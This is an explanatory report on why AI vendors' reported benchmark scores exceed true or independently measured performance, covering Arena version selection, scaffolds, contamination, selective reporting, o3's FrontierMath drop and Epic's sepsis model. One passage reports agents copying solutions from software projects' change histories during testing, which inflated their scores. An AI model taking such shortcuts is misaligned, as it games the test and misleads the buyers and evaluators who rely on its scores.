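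## How do vendors' reported scores come to be too high?

Repeated tuning is one of several ways a vendor's score can exceed its system's true performance. Vendors can also report the best of many versions, measure under favorable settings, choose benchmarks that suit their system, or train on the test itself. Most of these require no intent to mislead, so even an honest vendor's score may be too high. Most also raise some vendors' scores more than others', which can change which system ranks first.

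### The best of many versions

On Arena, a leaderboard built from people's votes, a model's rating depends partly on which users happened to vote on it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some vendors privately tested several versions of a model there and could publish the one they preferred and withhold the rest. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

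If K versions are equally good and the luck in their ratings is independent, the highest rating will be too high by m_K × σ on average, where m_K is the expected maximum used earlier and σ is the standard deviation of the luck in one rating. For 27 versions, m_K is 2.0.

The size of the gain therefore depends on σ, and estimates of σ differ widely. In simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, which implies a σ of about 65 points, and a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, which implies a σ of about 27. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated spread was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of only 5.

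Later work supports the smaller figure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the gain from choosing the best of 27 versions by resampling real Arena votes. The gain was 45 points in a sample where the typical model had 163 votes, but about 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a newly listed model. On the Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes.

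Even so, 10 points can move a model up a few places. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, and the copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a vendor that publishes the better of two ratings can gain from noise alone.

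LMArena also argued that private testing helps vendors find their best model, which benefits customers. This is a good argument when the versions really differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the luck in their measured ratings has a standard deviation of 5. The highest-rated of 27 versions would then score about 32 points above the average version, and only about 3 of those points would be luck. On Arena, even those 3 points shrink as new users vote on the released model. For vendors that had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

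A fixed benchmark gets no new votes, so a lucky score stays high. The same problem arises when a language model replaces the human voters. Messing estimates that with such a judge, a vendor could gain 41 points from 27 attempts even at 3,464 comparisons per model, because more comparisons don't remove the quirks of one judge and one set of instructions. Averaging over three judges and five sets of instructions reduced the gain to 7 points.

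Comparing versions before a release is normal development, so a vendor can overstate its score this way without intending to mislead. If every vendor tested the same number of equally varied versions, all their scores would be overstated by a similar amount. But Singh and colleagues found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions, Google 10, the startup Reka one, and academic laboratories none. LMArena said that its rules let any developer test as many versions as its capacity allowed. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

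### Testing one version and releasing another

Choosing the best version helps customers only if they receive that version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the model that followed the 27 private tests entered the public ranking in second place. But the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena differed from the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, LMArena said that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

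Meta said in its defense that it experimented with many versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental." A Meta vice president also denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit." According to The Decoder, he said the team used different models for different benchmarks.

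If a vendor has three versions of a system and reports each benchmark from whichever version did best on it, every score can be accurate even though no customer can buy a system that achieves them all. Collecting more votes or adding more tasks doesn't fix this, because it gives a more precise score for a version that may not be the one the customer buys. Someone at the vendor has to know that the versions differ, so this is a more deliberate choice than reporting the luckiest of several equal versions. The overstatement affects only the vendors that do this.

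### Prompts and scaffolds

Even with a single version of a model, the vendor has to choose how to run it. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied the choice of prompt for embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can find similar passages. The main benchmark for these models, MTEB, uses one prompt per task and lets developers supply their own. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran six models on 11 tasks with about 40 sensible prompts per task, and compared the results with the reported scores.

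Most of the models tended to have reported scores above their median scores across the 40 prompts. With its best prompts, bge-large rose from fifth place to third when the other five models kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first when the others used their worst prompts, though no vendor controls its rivals' prompts.

A score above the median isn't necessarily overstated, because a developer should know which prompts suit its model, and customers who use the same prompt may get the same benefit. Some reported scores were too low. The BGE family's scores on three tasks were near the bottom of the range, presumably because nobody had looked for a better prompt. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that a developer can unintentionally inflate a score by reporting the score from whichever prompt worked best during development. Developers put different amounts of effort into this search, so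 the inflation varies by vendor.

For agents, the scaffold matters more than the wording of the prompt. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of many models, reports that switching scaffolds changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both are far larger than the 0.9 points due to luck in the leading scores on that benchmark.

A scaffold can suit one model better than another. Messing analyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The benefit of a scaffold varied between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A vendor that tried six scaffolds and reported the best would therefore gain about 4.4 points, on average, over a vendor that picked one at random. Once Messing allowed for this variation, none of the 16 gaps between models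 ranked next to each other exceeded the margin of error.

The 4.4-point gain may overstate what a company gets if it connects the model to its own software, but a customer who buys a coding product that includes the scaffold should keep the gain. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the vendor's own product to find out how much a system can do, but warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test.

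Smaller decisions also affect scores. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a gain of 23 points on tau-bench, a customer service test, from using its own. For two earlier models, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of technical problems. If a system scored 70% on those tasks and would have failed the other 23, its full score would be 66.8%. Epoch AI uses only 484 tasks for similar reasons, so leaving some out doesn't show that a vendor was trying to raise its score.

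### The figures in OpenAI's Astra announcement

Some of these choices became visible when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, because archived copies of the announcement contained different numbers. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared the copies. The table shows the percentages for two of the tests. The first measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better.

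| Test | Model | First copy | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 80.5 | 83.0 |

Astra's mathematics score never changed, but its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6 because Fable 5.1's score changed. A vendor's announcement usually includes its rivals' scores. For a buyer choosing between two systems, a rival's score that is 5 points too low does the same harm as a vendor's own score that is 5 points too high.

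OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of "available model performance." Some corrections raised competitors' scores. On a healthcare test, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Anthropic's Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. An engineer at Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. The changes are weak evidence of an intent to mislead, but they show that a difference of several points can depend on choices that readers never see.

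The announcement's notes disclose some of those choices. According to one, scores are "the maximum at any effort," meaning the best result across settings that control how long the model reasons. A customer who runs the model at a cheaper setting should expect lower scores. In another case, OpenAI raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Under the definition used here, all 6 of those added percentage points are overstatement.

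The largest difference came from the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, the organization behind the benchmark found that Astra scored 99.9% with an especially powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one. Both results are independent and accurate, so a buyer needs to know which setup is closer to their own as well as who ran the test.

### Choosing which benchmarks to report

A vendor can also publish only its best scores, without changing any of them. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 different benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common in 24.5%.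 If developers chose benchmarks independently, two announcements would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

A system can look better than it is overall when its vendor chooses which benchmarks to highlight. Suppose a vendor runs 20 benchmarks, and its system's lead over a rival varies across them with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the vendor highlights the five with the largest leads, their average lead will be about 3.6 points larger than the average over all 20. If luck contributes a standard deviation of 1.8 points, it accounts for 36% of the variance, so about 1.3 of the 3.6 points would disappear on new tasks. The other 2.3 points reflect real strengths, which will benefit a buyer whose work resembles those five benchmarks. Other buyers will get a smaller lead than the vendor showed, even if luck is the only thing inflating the individual scores.

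Developers sometimes write the tests as well. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used to evaluate its own model, 10 of them from OpenAI. A developer may have good reasons for this, such as when no test exists for a new ability. But it is also likely to write tests for the things it has worked hardest on.

The study can't show how much of the variety comes from vendors picking good results. It covers announcements but not the longer technical documents, where vendors may report more benchmarks, and a model that produces images needs different tests from one that writes code. Vendors always choose deliberately what to highlight, but they may not intend to mislead. The effect differs by vendor because each highlights different strengths. A buyer can remove most of it by asking every finalist for results on the same benchmarks, including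 those missing from its announcement.

### Test answers in the training data

Contamination often happens by accident. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 public software projects, and developers commonly train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's check for this, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to try to elicit details that could only have come from training.

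All three models had seen at least some of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the task description and the exact correction the project's programmers had written. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

The audit also found errors that lower scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its earlier models often failed, and 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had serious flaws. Some of the automatic checks required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. If nobody could solve the flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%.

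The two problems interact, because a model that has memorized the original correction has also memorized the details that the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning cited the release in which the project added a setting that the checks required but the description did not mention. If leaked knowledge explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 points to the score. The true figure could be lower, since the model may have guessed some details, or higher, since leaks could also have helped on ordinary tasks.

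All three vendors' models had seen some of the tasks, so part of this overstatement is shared. OpenAI published examples of leaks but didn't estimate how many points each model gained, so we can't tell from its audit whether contamination changed the ranking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which tested base models for leaked questions, provides better evidence that exposure can differ greatly between vendors.

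OpenAI's recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, soon had problems too. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a system with an 80.3% pass rate must have passed some broken ones. It could have done so through leaked answers, good guesses or checks that were too lenient. OpenAI's two audits had found each of these in at least one of the two benchmarks.

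An agent can also find answers while taking the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inflated scores on other agent benchmarks where agents could access the answers. This can happen without the vendor's knowledge, and it inflates some vendors' scores more than others' if their systems look for such shortcuts more often.

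### Training for the test

A vendor can train for a benchmark without using any of its questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data with different shares of Arena conversations and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar questions whose answers are graded by a language model. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that a fixed test without human votes can't show what would happen on Arena itself.

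If the gain also appears on fresh questions of the same kind, it counts as true performance on that benchmark, even if it does little for a buyer whose work is different. It still favors vendors that receive more of the benchmark's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

Training on the test questions themselves is more direct, and a vendor may not need many of them to reach first place. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of a benchmark's component datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model first. When the ranking uses average scores, the best strategy is to start with the datasets where the model has the most room to improve and add more until the total gain closes the gap with the leader. Suppose a model trails the leader by 3 points on the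 average of MMLU's 57 subjects. It needs 3 × 57 = 171 points of improvement in total to catch up, so raising five weak subjects by 40 points each would be enough.

The table shows how many datasets the median model would need under four ways of combining the results. BIG-Bench Hard is the older reasoning test mentioned earlier.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
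|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Beats each rival on at least half of the datasets | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of models matched or beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

Gordienko and colleagues found that the last rule is the hardest to manipulate, because a large gain on one dataset counts for no more than narrowly coming first on it. However, adding or removing other models can change the order of two finalists. Average scores are much more common, and they are easier to manipulate, particularly on MMLU.

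A buyer has more reason to worry about models near the top than about the median model, because they need fewer datasets to reach first place. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could have taken first place by training on five subjects or fewer when models are ranked by average score, compared with one model under the last rule. These figures assume that training on a dataset produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on the others. In practice, a leak may raise a score by less, in which case a developer would need more datasets than the table shows.

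The calculation describes a deliberate attempt, but the same datasets would have the same effect if they entered the training data by accident. Either way, only that vendor's score is inflated, unless rivals have trained on the same material. Buyers are less likely to be misled if they check the results on each dataset as well as the average. A system that leads because of exceptional scores on five subjects, but trails on most of the other 52, deserves a closer look before anyone pays extra for its top ranking.

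## How far do vendors' scores exceed independent results?

The buyer or a third party runs an independent test, without the vendor choosing the tasks or settings. If the test uses the same benchmark as the vendor did, the gap between the two scores shows how much the vendor gained from its choice of settings, version and run. The gap excludes any advantage from leaked answers or tuning to the test's questions, because these raise the independent score too. Luck in the choice of questions mostly cancels out, since both tests use the same ones.

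Two collections of gaps between vendors' scores and independent results seem to conflict. In one, vendors' scores are 5 points too high on average, and in the other there is no significant difference.

### 194 matched pairs

The larger comparison is *Close, But How Close?* (2026), which Sam Donahue produced as a fellow of SPAR, an AI safety research program. Donahue combined 2,315 scores from LLM Stats, a site that collects vendors' reported scores, with 5,031 from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models itself, and 353 from Epoch AI's database, which holds both kinds. The sources often use different names for the same model or benchmark, so Donahue used a language model to match them. This produced 194 pairs, each with a vendor's score and an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark.

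Vendors' scores were 5.0 points higher on average than independent results, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55. The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers. The project's home page gives a p-value of 0.29 for the difference, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. These results don't prove that the two groups report equally accurate scores, but they give buyers no good reason to discount one country's scores more than the other's.

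According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, gold pairs match on model, benchmark and method, silver pairs are uncertain on one of these, and bronze pairs used explicitly different methods. Donahue discarded pairs whose models or benchmarks differed but kept bronze ones, so part of the 5 points may come from differences in method. Donahue set aside pairs with extreme gaps in case they were data-entry errors, and published a list of 27 problems with the analysis. One of the most serious was a bias toward reasoning variants of models. If the vendor's score and the independent score come from different variants, a gap can appear even if nobody overstated anything.

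### Eight models on one science test

Epoch AI made a smaller, simpler comparison on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. It compared eight developers, using the best model from each that Epoch AI had tested itself. The table gives scores in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Reported | Measured by Epoch AI | Gap | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
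|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The reported scores exceed Epoch AI's by an average of 0.7 points, and none of the gaps is statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so its "reported" figure is one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. Without it, the average gap is 1.1 points, and six of the seven remaining scores are higher than Epoch AI's.

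The lack of statistically significant gaps is weak evidence by itself that the vendors' scores were accurate. Epoch AI's method can only detect gaps of at least about twice the standard error, or 4 to 6 points. If every vendor had overstated its score by exactly 5 points, six of the eight models would still have shown no significant gap. The small size of the gaps is much better evidence.

Other checks on GPQA Diamond mostly agree. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, reproduced the score DeepSeek reported for V4, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. But Epoch AI found a large gap for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap, but finds such causes hard to trace because testers often don't publish their prompts. The comparison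 of eight models excludes this case because it includes only one model per developer, and Anthropic's is Opus 4.1.

### How both can be right

The two comparisons cover different tests and models. Vendors have fairly few decisions to make about how to run a multiple-choice test, but many more when testing agents, including the choice of scaffold, which can change a score by more than 10 points. The average gap in Donahue's pairs varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI also looked only at each developer's best model, the one outsiders are most likely to check.

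The averages may also hide how similar most of the gaps are. Donahue's gaps are skewed to the right, so a minority of large ones pull up the average. Suppose four reported scores in five were half a point too low and the fifth was 27 points too high. The average gap would be 5.0 points, yet most pairs would look like Epoch AI's. The methodology page gives one such pair for a model called MiMo-V2-Flash, with a reported 83.7% and an independent 83.5% on GPQA Diamond. It calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average. That is inconsistent with an average of 5.0, but the median gap could be that small.

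### How much the gaps vary

As the ten-vendor example showed, the buyer's choice depends on the spread of overstatement, σ_b, and not on its average. Donahue's interval allows a rough estimate of that spread. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the square root of their number. The standard deviation is therefore

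(6.55 − 3.51)/(2 × 1.96) × √194 = 10.8

or about 11 points. This treats the pairs as independent, although many probably share a vendor or even a model. Epoch AI's eight gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. That is smaller than the standard error of a typical score in the comparison, so those data are consistent with no real differences between vendors at all.

The next table shows what these estimates would mean for a buyer choosing among ten vendors when, as before, true performance varies by 4 points and luck by 2. The second column compares the buyer's expected gain over a random choice with the gain from knowing every system's true performance. The last column is for a choice between two vendors.

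| Spread of overstatement, σ_b | Share of the attainable gain kept | Winner's true performance above average | Winner's vendor-specific overstatement | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 5.5 | 0 | 85% |
| 1.6 | 84% | 5.2 | 0.8 | 82% |
| 4 | 67% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 73% |
| 8 | 44% | 2.7 | 10.7 | 64% |
| 11 | 34% | 2.1 | 15.7 | 61% |

Reported scores are nearly as useful as perfect information if Epoch AI's gaps are representative, but if σ_b is 11, choosing whichever of two systems has the higher reported score is only somewhat better than tossing a coin.

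The true figure is probably well below 11, because the spread in Donahue's gaps has other causes besides overstatement. Differences in settings are probably the largest. For example, Forlini gives OpenAI's reported score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.99%, which is almost the same as the independent result with the more powerful scaffold but 37 points above the one with the standard scaffold. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the more powerful scaffold preserves the model's reasoning between requests. That scaffold was also cheaper to run, at $19,000 instead of $26,000, so for a customer who can use it, a 37-point gap in the data would not be overstatement.

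Some of the variation also comes from differences between benchmarks. If every vendor's score is 10 points too high on one benchmark and accurate on another, the pooled gaps will vary widely, but a buyer can still tell from either benchmark which system is best.

Random error in the independent tests explains little of the spread in Donahue's gaps. Variances add, so removing random error with a standard deviation of 3 points only reduces the gaps' standard deviation from 11 points to 10.6. Mistakes can have a larger effect, and Epoch AI says the biggest source of errors in evaluations is faults at the companies that provide access to models. For σ_b to be 4, as in the ten-vendor example, all these other causes would have to account for 87% of the variance in the gaps. That is a large share, but it is possible if many of the pairs used different settings.

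Another dataset suggests a figure in between. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results from 30 organizations. In 181 cases, more than one organization had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these the results differed by more than 5%. If that means 5 points and the differences follow a bell curve around zero, their standard deviation is a little under 8 points. This figure also includes differences in settings, and it depends heavily on which results one counts. In a broader set of results from more than one party, only 7.2% differed by that much.

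These estimates all cover only the overstatement that rerunning the same test can reveal, so they leave out contamination, which would add to σ_b. Donahue's treatment of extreme gaps may also have removed some of the worst real cases. A σ_b of 4 is a reasonable working assumption for a mixed set of benchmarks. A buyer could assume less for a simple question-and-answer test and a well-known model if contamination is unlikely.

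### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The gap that drew the most attention was for OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, before its release, o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems, according to Fortune (2025). Older models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that it scored about 10%. With roughly 300 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so luck can explain little of the drop.

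The scores differ partly because customers got a different model. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease version, said the public model was tuned for chat and product use and ran with less computing power. Candid.Technology similarly quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model also did clearly worse than the preview on ARC Prize's reasoning tests, so the drop was not limited to FrontierMath.

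The settings differed too. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said the 25% came from aggressive use of computing power while the model was answering. OpenAI had also published a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's 10%. The number of problems in FrontierMath had changed between the two tests.

OpenAI had therefore disclosed much of what a careful reader needed, but customers still couldn't buy the system that scored 25%. For them, most of the 15 points were overstatement, whatever OpenAI intended. The effect on their choice of model was more limited. In Epoch AI's results, o3 remained ahead of the Claude and Grok models that Crouse lists, but two other OpenAI models beat it: o3-mini and the smaller o4-mini, which scored between 15% and 19%. Someone who chose o3 for mathematics because of the 25% would have done better with either of those.

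Even the 10% was not entirely independent of OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI holds back. A June 2026 update, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so both of o3's scores come from a flawed version of the test.

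### Epic's sepsis model

One example from outside language models is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It has had more independent tests than most AI products. The usual score for such a model is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

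Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and pools the Michigan result with results from ten other sites. The average AUROC was 0.65, and individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

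The review compared Epic's figures with independent ones for several other products. The sepsis gap in the table uses the middle of Epic's range.

| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Independent average | Gap | Range across independent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.71–0.82 |
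| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.58–0.65 |

The gaps range from 0.01 to 0.15, so applying a single discount to all of Epic's scores would have been badly wrong for most of these products. Some of the gaps also reflect differences between patients. Two of the three independent studies of the end-of-life model included only people with cancer and found scores of 0.73 and 0.71. The third covered older adults in general and found 0.82, which makes the gap from Epic's score about half as large. However, Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavorable results, which would make the independent averages too high.

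Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that Epic's original sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a model can score well this way without telling them anything new. Wong, Currey and colleagues also mention that Epic had judged the model against nonclinical definitions of sepsis, and that it may have transferred poorly to new hospitals.

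Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. This time the independent results were mostly as good as the vendor's or better. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues measured 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four health systems, using 227,091 patient visits. The new version did better than the old one at every site, so a hospital choosing between the two on Epic's figures would have chosen correctly.

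All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before testing it, so a hospital that skips this step may do worse. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, which removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. Even with a good AUROC, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

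The difference between sites matters as much to a buyer as the comparison with Epic. The same product scored 0.82 in Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. A hospital that relied on the Cleveland result could be disappointed, even though the test was independent and carefully done.

### How few scores anyone checks

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download, and found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Türkoğlu drew the reports at random from 64 that a widely used software library links to. Two language models coded every report, a third settled their disagreements, and a program checked their quotations against the text, but no person checked the coding. The study covers only what vendors' own reports tell buyers, and outsiders may have tested some of the models after release.

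The same reports are also weak evidence of how vendors' models compare with rivals. Only eight reran the competing models under one setup, and 22 copied at least some of the competitors' scores from other reports. If the copied scores were produced under different settings, that difference may contribute to the vendor's lead.

Donahue's data also suggest that vendors' scores can rarely be checked. The three sources held about 2,500 developer-reported scores, from which Donahue could form only 194 pairs. If none of those scores were duplicates, fewer than one in ten had a usable independent counterpart. The models in the pairs are probably not typical, because testers concentrate on famous models and the vendors of those models know they are likely to be tested. Overstatement could be larger among the other models.

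Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection had a score from only one party. That party is often an independent tester, so the share of scores that are unchecked vendor claims is lower. Vendors were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Buyers therefore have less independent evidence on agents, where settings can change the score most.

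When both kinds of score exist, the vendor's usually lacks the details needed to explain a gap. For 180 combinations with results from both a vendor and an outsider, Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings, such as the limit on the length of a model's answer. They found none of these settings in the vendors' entries and 16.6% of them in the outsiders'. Outsiders can't repeat some tests at all. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's documentation for Astra doesn't give the number of questions in its internal hallucination test.

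Vendors also often report scores on different benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare their models even on their own figures. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, gathered 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores covered only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and developers used conflicting procedures on 38 of the benchmarks.

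Independent results, when they come, often arrive weeks to months after a model's release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026). A company that buys a model at launch will usually have only the vendor's score, and the vendor may be advertising its next model by the time outsiders have tested that one.

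## What happens in procurement when the most optimistic bidder wins?

Public agencies relied on sellers' unverified figures long before AI buyers did, and economists have tracked many of those purchases to completion. The usual case is a construction or repair contract, which the agency awards to the lowest bidder. Each bidder has to estimate what the work will cost. If the actual cost would be about the same for all of them, the lowest bid tends to come from the bidder that underestimated it most. It can also come from a bidder that expects to negotiate a higher price later, when replacing it would be difficult.

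The winner's underestimate grows with the number of bidders. Suppose a road repair would cost any contractor $1 million, and contractors' estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 10%. The lower of two estimates will be 5.6% too low on average, and the lowest of ten will be 15.4% too low. If every contractor uses the same percentage markup, the winner needs a markup of 6% to break even on average against one rival, and 18% against nine.

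### Bidders who allow for the curse

Experienced contractors seem to allow for the winner's curse when they bid. Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, analyzed bids for contracts with the State of New Jersey, using a model that allows for both costs common to all bidders and costs specific to each. In a large subset of the auctions, the median cost to the state rose as more firms competed. More competition normally pushes bids down, but it also worsens the winner's curse, and in these auctions bidders raised their bids to allow for the curse by more than competition lowered them.

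A conference draft with the same title, Hong (2000), gives more detail on the construction contracts, which date from 1989 to 1997. Highway work was very close to the pure case in which every bidder faces the same unknown cost, while in bridge repair the firms' own circumstances also mattered. In simulated highway auctions, the median bidder's markup rose from 50% with two bidders to over 70% with ten. These markups come from a fitted model, not from contractors' accounts, so their accuracy depends on the model.

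Contractors allow for the winner's curse because they pay for their own underestimates. An AI vendor has no similar reason to report a lower score when it faces more rivals, since the buyer bears the loss if the system performs worse than reported. Any allowance therefore has to come from the buyer.

### Cheaper contracts, later roads

Contractors have less reason to bid cautiously if they can renegotiate later. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2014) examines what happened in Italy when public authorities began choosing the lowest bid but could not fully hold bidders to their prices.

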